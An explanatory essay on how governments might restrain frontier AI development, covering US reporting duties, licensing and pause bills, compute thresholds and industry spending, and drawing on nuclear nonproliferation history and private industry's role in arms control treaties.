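# Private Companies, Domestic Coalitions and Government Restraint on Frontier AI

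## What would it mean for a government to restrain frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyze images and do many other jobs without a separate design for each. The models that qualify change over time, so people who need a sharper definition use either danger or size. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) adopts an existing definition based on danger, in which frontier models are highly capable foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines them mainly by size, as the models with the most training compute so far. Training compute is the number of arithmetic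 operations that chips perform to produce a model.

The size of a training run is a practical basis for regulation because developers can estimate the number of operations beforehand, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. According to Belfield, 10<sup>26</sup> operations had become the usual trigger for extra scrutiny by 2024, a level that only a few companies could reach, and only once or twice a year. But the number of operations is only a proxy for a model's abilities. If developers learned to get the same abilities with much less computing, their models would fall below the threshold, and Belfield concedes that his proposals would then be much less effective.

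Restraint is a government's decision to forgo, slow, cap or condition frontier AI development in its territory. Under this definition, a company's decision to delay its own model is not restraint, whatever its reasons.

### From reporting duties to renunciation

The lightest form of restraint is a reporting duty, under which a company must tell the government what it is doing but may then carry on. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the federal government before very large training runs and to share the results of safety tests, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* recounts. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. His own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, offers agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before its developer releases it to selected partners, which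 Biden's order did not. But companies can decline, so the scheme falls short even of a reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

The usefulness of companies' reports depends on how well the government can check them. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy, but not what it is computing.

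A government can also set conditions on release, letting a company train a model but requiring it to satisfy the government before selling it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes a 2025 Senate bill that would make Department of Energy testing mandatory for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. The weakness of a release condition is that the model already exists by the time the condition applies, so thieves can steal it and the company can use it internally. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, is meant to address part of this problem. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its deployment, if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

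Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's approval before starting a frontier training run. Belfield compares this to the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The developer would submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and the run would not go ahead unless the regulator was persuaded. Belfield suggests that a government could enforce this by letting only compliant companies accumulate the chips that a frontier run needs.

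A cap on training compute forbids developers from exceeding a set amount, whereas a reporting threshold imposes duties on those who do. A pause stops work for a set time or until the government has met some condition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines several of these forms. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. During that period the threshold would work as a cap. The cap would be low, since Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

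Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, interprets the bill as leaving something close to licensing in place after the pause. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, liken its maximum 20-year prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November 2026.

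A government can also pause the construction of data centers rather than the training of models. A bill of March 2026 would prohibit the construction of new AI data centers. Its explanatory text, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), cites a 2023 open letter that called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Unlike a halt to training, which takes effect at once, a halt to construction would leave companies free to use the data centers they have already built.

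The most demanding form, on the nuclear model, is never to start a national program at all.

### Two separate decisions

Renunciation is at the end of the scale because a government that didn't build a bomb didn't have one, as no company in its territory was going to build one to sell. This reasoning doesn't carry over to frontier AI, because companies already build the models. Whether to build its own models and whether to limit those companies are separate decisions for a government.

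A government's decision not to build frontier AI itself can matter surprisingly little. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. If every government had abstained that year, the frontier would have looked much the same. A state without its own program can also still obtain the capability. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs US national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff can use the most advanced models, which makes the government a customer.

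A state could also do the reverse and build frontier AI itself while limiting private developers. Belfield's proposed partnership between the United States, its allies and companies is a partial example. Frontier training would move to jointly run, heavily secured facilities, and the remaining projects would join over time. Most countries have no frontier developer to limit, and Belfield expected that the largest training runs would soon cost more than all but the richest companies and states could afford. Such a country may give up very little by saying that it will not build frontier AI.

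### Who controls what

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide what to train and when to release it. They hold the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and they usually know more than anyone else about what it can do. Belfield notes that until the early 2020s, governments learned of a new model when the company announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and alter them, so even the developer can no longer control the model.

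Cloud providers own data centers and rent out computing power, so they can see who is running very large jobs and refuse a customer. Renting also lets developers get around controls on chip sales. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centers, a loophole that the US Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule that month.

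Chip makers control the scarcest input. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

Government agencies can test models, issue or refuse export licenses, and put firms on trade blacklists. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Legislatures pass statutes and approve funding. Biden's order, which lasted less than fifteen months, suggests that only a statute gives a restraint some protection against the next president.

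These roles overlap. Google develops models, sells cloud services and finances much of its own construction, so a rule for one of these activities affects the others.

Investors and lenders decide how much of the expansion goes ahead. After third-quarter results, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion, Alphabet for $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion and Meta for $135 billion to $145 billion. The total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). These figures cover all capital projects, including data centers, so they overstate spending on frontier models. Most of the money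 does go to AI, however, according to a *New York Times* account cited in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

The companies can no longer pay for all this out of current earnings. According to a Reuters analysis cited in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, the same four companies and Oracle, a large builder of data centers, had capital spending of $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. Shareholders have noticed, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). In a Bank of America survey cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders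 to announce a spending cut within six months.

A pause on training would hit companies that have committed to very expensive equipment, some of it financed with other people's money. Investors might also slow frontier AI development before any government does. That would not be restraint in the sense used here, and it would last only as long as the investors' doubts.

### The nuclear comparison

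Much of the thinking about how states hold back from a dangerous technology comes from the study of nuclear weapons. Frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that directly affect what a government can do.

| | Nuclear weapons program | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The state | Private companies |
| Funder | The state budget | Company earnings, shareholders and lenders |
| Customer | The armed forces | Consumers, businesses and government agencies |
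| Where the expertise sits | State laboratories and their contractors | Mostly company research staff |
| Civilian revenue | None from the weapon; nuclear power is a separate business | Central to the business: subscriptions, cloud services, advertising |
| How visible the end product is | Physical weapons, with fuel plants and missiles that intelligence agencies watch | A file that is easy to copy; the data centers behind it are easy to see |

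The row on civilian revenue probably matters most for domestic politics. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors can allow the reactors and forbid the other two activities. They find no similar separation in AI, where a system that helps chemists find drugs might also help someone make a neurotoxin. A limit on frontier AI will therefore nearly always restrict something people are paying for.

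Restraint on AI also differs from nuclear restraint in what a state gives up. A country's first bomb changes its position at once, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). A state that stops short of the frontier therefore keeps a great deal of useful AI and gives up less than a state that renounced nuclear weapons did. But there is no obvious place to stop, and a rival that continues gains a little from every further step.

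Critics and defenders of the nuclear comparison disagree most about inputs. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers move advanced chips, Chinese firms may in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Belfield counters that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 worldwide. His figures make a good case that governments have leverage over the largest training runs today, but they don't show how long it will last. AI Frontiers has the stronger argument on that point.

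Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One group studies the first years after the discovery of fission, especially the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. These works usually conclude that rivals will reject a plan that appears to lock in one country's lead. A second group borrows ideas about strategy, such as deterrence through threats to an opponent's AI infrastructure. A third considers the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, as a model. The rest draw on the safety regulation of nuclear power, where an operator must show in advance that its risks stay below a set level.

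Throughout her review, Hatz returns to the differences between AI and nuclear technology that critics stress. Software is intangible, AI develops fast, inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Private companies lead AI development, whereas the state took control of nuclear technology early. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because nuclear history supplies concepts, widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, and, through these same differences, shows what is unlikely to work for AI. Her argument is persuasive within its scope, but none of her four groups of studies focuses on the domestic politics of restraint. Domestic political maneuvering appears mainly as one of several reasons why support for the Baruch Plan eroded.

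Ideas from political science help fill that gap. A domestic coalition is a set of groups within a country, such as firms, agencies, parties or voters, that act together to get a policy adopted. Scott Sagan and Etel Solingen used the interests of such groups to explain why some states sought nuclear weapons and others did not. AI coalitions also include companies with customers and shareholders, which nuclear coalitions mostly lacked.

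A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it later will still be in the promiser's interest. When a government promises restraint in frontier AI, it is making a promise about how private companies will behave, so other states have to judge whether it will still want to hold those companies back and whether it will be able to.

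## How did domestic coalitions shape decisions about nuclear weapons?

For decades, most policymakers and scholars believed that a state would build nuclear weapons if it faced a serious military threat it could not meet another way, and otherwise would not. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, argued that this consensus was dangerously inadequate and added two other explanations. The first is based on norms, and holds that governments may build or renounce nuclear weapons because of what the choice signifies about their country. The second is his domestic politics model, in which nuclear programs serve the interests of agencies, scientists and politicians, whether or not they improve national security.

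### Sagan's domestic politics model

Three kinds of actor recur in the histories Sagan examined. The first is the nuclear energy establishment, meaning officials in state laboratories and civilian reactor facilities. Parts of the military often join it, usually in the air force but sometimes in navies that want nuclear propulsion. Politicians get involved in countries where a party or the public strongly favors the bomb.

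The push for a nuclear weapon tends to start in laboratories, where scientists propose it because the work is technically exciting and keeps money and prestige coming in. They then look for, and sometimes create, sponsors among military officers whose responsibilities give them a reason to want it. Together they lobby the executive and the legislature. They encourage alarming views of foreign threats, promote friendly politicians, and shape what ministers believe about the program's costs and benefits. The coalition can prevail through direct political power or by controlling the information the government uses to decide.

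Sagan accepts that foreign threats exist but thinks they are open to interpretation, so supporters of a nuclear program can use a rival's test to justify what they already wanted. He calls nuclear weapons programs "solutions looking for a problem". Defenders of the security explanation accept that agencies fight over weapons, but think they fight only over details, such as whether to build 500 missiles or 1,000. These defenders expect everyone to agree quickly on the need to respond when a rival acquires the bomb.

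Sagan drew the model's logic from studies of weapons procurement in the United States and the Soviet Union. He concedes that nobody had worked out when pro-bomb coalitions form or when they win. The model is therefore useful for showing historians where to look, but it is a poor basis for prediction.

### India, 1964 to 1974

India is a good test of this disagreement. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. If security had been decisive, India should have started a crash program or sought a nuclear protector, and it did neither. US intelligence agencies estimated in 1963 that India could test a weapon by 1967 or 1968, but it did not do so until 1974. Indian officials also rejected bilateral guarantees as incompatible with non-alignment, refused to consider foreign bases, and publicly doubted that any guarantee would be credible.

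The Chinese test started a long argument inside the Indian government. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed building a nuclear arsenal, partly because he thought the estimated cost of $42 million to $84 million was too high. Homi Bhabha, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied loudly for the ability to build one. He claimed that India could have a bomb in 18 months and that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million. His figure left out the reactors, the plants for separating plutonium, and the cost of taking scientists away from development projects.

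Shastri rebuked legislators for quoting Bhabha's figures, but he also agreed to a classified project that would enable India to set off a "peaceful nuclear explosion" within six months of a political decision. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, who opposed all nuclear explosives, including "peaceful" ones, then ordered a halt to the preparations. This episode does not fit Sagan's model well. The commission's institutional interest in a bomb presumably did not change when Sarabhai took over, yet its policy reversed, so an agency head's personal convictions can outweigh the agency's interests.

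After Sarabhai died in 1971, the commission's pro-bomb scientists began lobbying Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and allied with the defense laboratories, whose help they needed to make the explosive lenses for a device. Gandhi approved the test with the advice of a very small circle of personal advisers and nuclear scientists. Nobody asked the armed services how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans. The defense minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion of May 18, 1974, and the foreign minister got 48 hours' notice. The government had no systematic program of further tests and was unprepared when Canada immediately ended its nuclear assistance.

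Gandhi had pressing reasons to want a success, because her support had fallen to a record low over the months before the test, amid a recession, riots and the lingering effects of a split in her Congress Party. In June 1974 the Indian Institute of Public Opinion found that 91% of literate adults knew about the explosion, and 90% of those were personally proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third in the month after the test. The institute attributed part of the rise to her breaking of a railway strike at the time, so the polls do not show how much of it the test caused.

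Sagan does not claim to have proved his case. Gandhi asked no questions at the critical secret meetings and never explained her approval. She later denied that domestic concerns had influenced her, though she acknowledged that the test would have been useful for elections. The exclusion of the armed services is better evidence for his case than the polls, since a government that wanted a deterrent would surely have asked its generals how they would use it. But Gandhi's domestic troubles explain the timing of the test better than they explain India's ability to conduct it. Scientists had been working toward an explosion, with interruptions, since Shastri's compromise, which he made during a debate that the Chinese test had set off.

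### South Africa and Ukraine

Sagan also uses his model to explain why governments give up nuclear weapons. He expects reversals after domestic political change, when new leaders can blame their predecessors for a failed policy or when outgoing leaders distrust their successors.

South Africa fits this account fairly well. President F. W. de Klerk said that the country had built its bombs to deter a Soviet threat, which grew after Cuban forces entered Angola in 1975. But the minister of mines had approved research on nuclear devices on his own authority in 1971, and the nuclear power and mining industries championed it, partly for use in mining. The first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver. In September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, the newly elected de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the country's six weapons. His government then burned the program's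 records before revealing that it had existed. Sagan infers that the government feared leaving the bomb to the African National Congress, the liberation movement that was likely to take power. The burned records are better evidence for this than the timing, because the 1988 agreement on Namibia's independence had already removed part of the threat.

Ukraine is harder to explain with the model. It inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Public support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993. Retired officers lobbied for an arsenal, and Leonid Kuchma, who became president in 1994, came from the missile industry. Parliament nevertheless voted overwhelmingly in November 1994 to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a non-nuclear state. Sagan explains this by a change in norms. In the 1960s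 a new nuclear power would have been grouped with France, but by the 1990s it would have been grouped with North Korea and Iraq. The treaty also made it easier for the United States and its allies to coordinate economic threats and offers.

### Solingen's two coalitions

In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, Solingen (1994) centers her theory on economic pressure of this kind. She argues that whether a government has its own reasons to give in to it depends on which groups keep that government in power.

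An outward-looking coalition depends on trade and foreign investment. Its main members are exporters, large banks and firms that can survive without state protection, as well as the central bank and the finance ministry. Highly skilled workers in exporting industries often support it. An inward-looking coalition relies on protection, state enterprise and nationalism. Its members include firms that compete with imports, state employees, unskilled workers, and politicians who use state companies for patronage. Militaries that import their arms may join, as do radical religious movements in some regions.

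Nuclear ambiguity, in which a state refuses to rule out building a bomb, began to hurt outward-looking coalitions in the 1970s. The United States, and then a wider group of supplier countries, started restricting such states' access to technology, capital and markets. These penalties gave new groups a reason to care about nuclear policy. A company that wants to import advanced computers may ignore its government's refusal to renounce the bomb until that policy threatens those imports.

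Outward-looking coalitions also have a domestic reason to close nuclear programs, which enlarge the state, absorb money with little supervision, and strengthen the bureaucracies that economic reformers are trying to cut. Closing a program therefore weakens their opponents at home while gaining them credit abroad. Inward-looking leaders depend less on foreign markets, so penalties hurt them less, and they can use the bomb as a symbol of independence. Solingen developed the theory further in her 2007 book *Nuclear Logics*. Her later reply to reviewers, *Author's Response*, describes the two strategies as rival models of political survival.

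Solingen's argument covers only second-tier states that have neither openly built nuclear weapons nor firmly renounced them, which she calls fence-sitters. The term describes a political stance rather than a technical level, so it includes Israel, with its presumed arsenal, as well as states with only a research effort. It excludes the first five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Solingen accepts that competition over security explains their decisions almost by itself. They also made those decisions before the NPT existed and in a much less integrated world economy. The theory also excludes Ukraine, which already had nuclear weapons on its territory when it became independent and so never had to decide whether to acquire them.

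### Argentina and Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan

Solingen follows Argentina's nuclear program through several changes of coalition. President Juan Perón relied on protected manufacturers, state firms and trade unions. He rejected foreign borrowing and started a nuclear program in the same spirit of self-reliance. In the early 1950s he announced that Argentina had mastered fusion, based on a false claim by an Austrian physicist. After a coup removed Perón in 1955, the navy protected the program. Economic reformers tried to cut it in the 1960s and again after 1976, but they never held power securely enough to overcome the navy.

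Outward-looking coalitions took firmer control of Argentina and Brazil around 1990, under Presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor de Mello. In November 1990 the two countries renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to set up mutual inspections. Collor closed suspected test sites. Menem put Argentina's program under a planning director whose main goal was to privatize it.

A declining military threat does not explain this well. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1828, so there was little threat to decline. As Sagan points out, Argentina's defeat by nuclear-armed Britain in the Falklands War of 1982 should have made a bomb more attractive. But the timing does not fully fit Solingen's theory either. Nuclear cooperation began in 1980 under two military presidents who had only partly opened their economies. It continued in the mid-1980s under civilian governments that were not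 ready for full liberalization either, so the coalitions of 1990 completed a process that earlier governments had begun.

The same history counts against the idea that democracy produces nuclear restraint. Dictatorships in South America opened the way to an agreement, while elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to reach one.

South Korea's government under Park Chung-hee considered building a bomb in 1971, but its survival depended on rapid economic growth, which depended on American and Japanese loans, investors and customers. When the United States threatened a major break in economic relations, Park canceled the program, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, also yielded to American demands. It needed export markets and foreign investment, and it used the reserves earned from exports to offset Taiwan's diplomatic isolation.

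North Korea pursued nuclear weapons even though both China and the Soviet Union protected it. Solingen attributes this to leaders who had built their authority on self-reliance.

Solingen's boldest claim in 1994 was about states, other than the first five nuclear powers, that had considered a nuclear option over the previous three decades. She wrote that none had endorsed a nuclear-weapon-free zone (a regional agreement to keep such weapons out) under a nationalist coalition. The pattern is impressive, but the number of states is small and much depends on how she classifies their governments. Most real coalitions are mixtures, as she acknowledges, and an analyst who already knows the outcome may be tempted to choose the label that fits. Solingen makes the same complaint about the security explanation, whose supporters can wait for a nuclear test and then conclude that the state must have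 felt acutely insecure.

### Security and American pressure

Sagan agrees that security concerns best explain the largest number of decisions to build the bomb, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan. An explanation based only on domestic politics would therefore be wrong about most of the successful programs.

Solingen replies that many insecure states never built a bomb, including Vietnam, Singapore, Chile, Egypt and Jordan, which had no outside security guarantee. She also objects that security arguments can support almost any policy. In the 1960s, analysts could use them to argue for or against Japan acquiring nuclear weapons or trusting American protection.

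This is a good answer to the view that insecurity alone explains decisions about nuclear weapons. It is still compatible with the more modest view that threats create an interest in the bomb and domestic coalitions influence whether the government acts on it. Solingen is close to this view. She allows that the balance of power may matter more than political survival in some cases, and considers her argument compatible with versions of realism that include domestic politics.

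American pressure on allies is a more serious rival explanation because it also applies to Solingen's best cases. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* studies West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969. It concludes that a promise of protection may not be enough to stop an ally, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon it militarily. West Germany was a major exporter, so Solingen's theory implies that it should have needed less persuading. But most of this happened before the NPT opened for signature in 1968 and before the trade penalties of the 1970s, so it is a weak test of a theory about the period that followed.

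Other research on alliances is closer to her view. In *Atomic Assurance*, which covers West Germany, Japan and South Korea, Alexander Lanoszka argues that American coercion mattered less than people assume. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, he finds that an ally's economic or technological reliance on its protector works better. An outward-looking coalition brings such reliance with it.

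Solingen replies that similar pressure and protection failed elsewhere. Superpower commitments did not keep Pakistan, Iraq or North Korea from pursuing the bomb, while Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions without a superpower guarantee. In the 1970s, President Nixon and other American officials signaled that they might tolerate or even welcome a Japanese bomb, but Japan still abstained. She concedes that Japan had too many reasons to abstain for any single one to explain its decision, and that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are easy cases for the argument that alliances produce nuclear restraint.

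The two explanations seem to fit together in South Korea, where Park's dependence on trade explains why an American economic threat worked on him. But he canceled the nuclear program only after the threat, and Solingen does not show that South Korean exporters would have stopped him without it. An outward-looking coalition may therefore be more likely to accept restraint under foreign pressure than to initiate it.

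### India's tests of 1998

In May 1998 a new Indian government, led by Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), set off five nuclear explosions and declared the country a nuclear weapons state. The tests support Solingen's argument less clearly than they first appear to. Solingen had described the BJP in 1994 as an inward-looking party, and its platform at that time combined calls to ban foreign loans, investment and imports with a call to build and deploy nuclear weapons. But India had been opening its economy since 1991, and the BJP continued to open it once in office. The government wanted foreign investment, yet it took a step that was almost certain to bring sanctions.

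Several explanations of India's tests have little to do with economic strategy. Hymans, a political scientist, attributes them mainly to Vajpayee's nationalism, which defined India by its opposition to Pakistan, whereas his secular predecessors had cared more about India's place in the wider world. Joeck (1999), in *Nuclear Developments in India and Pakistan*, also holds the BJP mainly responsible, but he points to its new approach to security, including its calculations about a long-term Chinese threat. Brookings' *Nuclear Weapons and Conflict in South Asia* puts more weight on events of the preceding six to ten years, most of which pushed India toward some kind of nuclear breakout. On that view, the BJP inherited much of the pressure to act but still chose how to do so. Shortly before the tests, the head of the party's foreign policy cell suggested that India might declare itself a nuclear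 power without testing.

Coalition politics also made testing attractive. Vernon Hewitt of Bristol University, cited in Times Higher Education's *The latest research from this year's political studies conference*, pointed out that the BJP's other policies would have split its partners immediately, whereas the bomb was popular and already in the party's manifesto. Sagan's account of 1974 similarly describes a weak government and a device that scientists had ready.

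Economic opening may even have hastened the tests. By the late 1990s, Indian weapons scientists expected testing to become more costly as the country's economy grew more integrated with the rest of the world. Solingen argues that integration discourages nuclear programs by raising their economic cost, but here the prospect of more damaging sanctions later gave supporters of the bomb a reason to test soon. She acknowledges that outward-looking leaders might miscalculate and appeal too strongly to nationalism, but that hardly describes a party that had promised the bomb to its voters. The 1998 tests are the clearest sign that an opening economy does not by itself create a coalition strong enough to stop a nuclear program.

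### What a coalition for restraint needs

In both theories, restraint depends on people who stand to lose from a nuclear program and know it. The trade penalties of the 1970s showed exporters what they could lose. Sagan suggested making the loss more obvious by having lenders deduct the estimated budget of any suspected weapons program from a country's loans. A finance minister would then have a specific figure to use in arguing against the scientists.

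Opponents of a nuclear program also need information from outside it. Shastri could challenge Bhabha because he had another estimate, and Sagan recommends that outsiders supply accurate figures on economic costs, environmental harm and the risk of accidents. Civilian control of the military matters for a similar reason, since ministers cannot easily oppose a program they don't know about, such as the secret one Brazil's armed forces ran in the 1980s.

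Scientists and officers will resist less if they have other work. Sagan's examples include joint research between American and Russian weapons laboratories and a larger peacekeeping role for Pakistan's army. A treaty can also strengthen opponents of a national bomb, because it gives some officials in foreign and defense ministries a career stake in it and gives rise to independent groups that campaign for it. The existing nuclear powers weaken these opponents when they refuse to ban tests or threaten to use nuclear weapons first, since supporters of a bomb can then point to the double standard.

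Solingen is more concerned with whether an outward-looking government can survive long enough to keep its promises. Policy changed quickly where the groups exposed to foreign penalties were united and faced little opposition, as in South Korea and Taiwan. Weak governments had to take on partners who disliked the bargain, and their opponents accused them of selling out to foreigners. She therefore wants the rewards of restraint, such as debt relief, aid and access to markets, to reach people beyond the banks and exporters. Harsh conditions from the International Monetary Fund can bring down the coalition that would have accepted a nuclear agreement. A struggling government can also use the threat from nationalists to negotiate easier terms.

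Solingen warns that broad sanctions can unite a country behind an uncompromising leader, and that isolating a whole state may ruin the domestic opponents of its nuclear program. She favors a mix of penalties and rewards that strengthens those opponents.

India in 1991 shows how little a weak coalition can do. Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao had begun the country's most serious economic opening, but he led a minority government and the BJP had just done well in elections. When Pakistan proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone, his government neither accepted nor completely rejected the offer, and settled for exchanging lists of the two countries' nuclear facility locations.

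## When have private companies helped or blocked arms control?

Most of the people who fought over nuclear weapons in these histories worked for the state, but in the United States, private companies built and ran plants that made the material for bombs. Diplomats later proposed arms control measures that would send inspectors to private reactors, chemical plants and drug factories, and the owners lobbied to protect their interests.

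### Contractors and the government monopoly

In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the program to build the atomic bomb), asked the chemical company DuPont to take over plutonium production. DuPont's engineers reviewed the research for a week, and the company concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. It accepted anyway. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the company refused any profit beyond a one-dollar fee because critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War. The government paid the costs, took all patent rights and covered any losses or liabilities.

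DuPont insisted on complete control of the work. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the company recommended the equipment for the plant in Washington State, the University of Chicago agreed, and the government accepted the choice.

This control extended only to engineering. The government was the only customer for the plutonium, and it could find another contractor. When DuPont asked to leave in September 1945, the secretary of war pleaded with it to stay. It left the following year, General Electric took over, and Hanford went on making plutonium. DuPont came back in 1950 to build reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, again for a dollar. Time's *How to Make a Buck* called the site the hydrogen bomb plant. President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January of that year, months before the government approached the company. A contractor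 could cause the government real inconvenience by turning down the work, but it did not decide whether the country built bombs.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime arrangement into a monopoly. As The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains, a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, would manage all development of nuclear technology, both peaceful and military. The Act also gave the president considerable power over weapons production policy. Truman had told Senator Brien McMahon, the bill's sponsor, that the Commission should be able to carry out immediately any international agreement on inspection or on the production of bomb material. The president could have kept a promise of restraint simply by giving orders to his own agency.

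In 1954 Congress opened part of this monopoly with an Act that let private companies own and operate reactors under license. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel for another decade and of the weapons permanently. The Commission then had to both promote the industry and police it. Critics saw a conflict of interest, and in 1974 Congress split the agency in two, as *Atomic Energy Acts* recounts. Civilian nuclear power affected arms control mainly by giving companies, in the United States and abroad, reactor designs and fuel processes to protect from inspectors.

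### Inspectors in civilian nuclear plants

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their civilian nuclear material. West Germany and Japan, which had ambitious nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, feared that inspectors would pass trade secrets to foreign competitors. They also objected that the treaty exempted the nuclear powers' industries from safeguards. The United States and Britain tried to address this objection in 1967 by offering to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA.

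The two countries largely got the narrow inspections they wanted. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for safeguards agreements under the treaty, requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A government can keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises and have inspectors read them there. It can also object to an individual inspector, although repeated refusals go to the agency's board. Inspectors track the flow of nuclear material with instruments at "strategic points", so the operator avoids a search of the whole plant.

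It is hard to say how many of these concessions the companies won. The IAEA's safeguards rules from the 1960s already required every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, so the clause protecting them was not a new concession. The idea of strategic points is better evidence of industrial influence, since West German nuclear researchers had promoted it. The concessions may also have weakened inspections. In the 1980s Iraq was able to pursue a secret weapons program at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, because they went only to the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material.

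### The chemical industry's treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which countries began signing in 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and subjects commercial plants to inspection. The head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main American trade group, promoted the treaty to senators, though few people expected the chemical industry to like it. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reports his remark that senators acted surprised whenever he came to do so.

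The association explained its support at an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Its members did not make chemical weapons, so the ban would cost them no sales. But they made ingredients for medicines, pesticides and fire prevention that someone could convert into weapons. American companies already faced strict export controls, and the treaty would require other countries to do the same as the United States. If the Senate refused to ratify, countries in the treaty would have to restrict chemical trade with the United States, whose chemical industry exported more than $60 billion a year.

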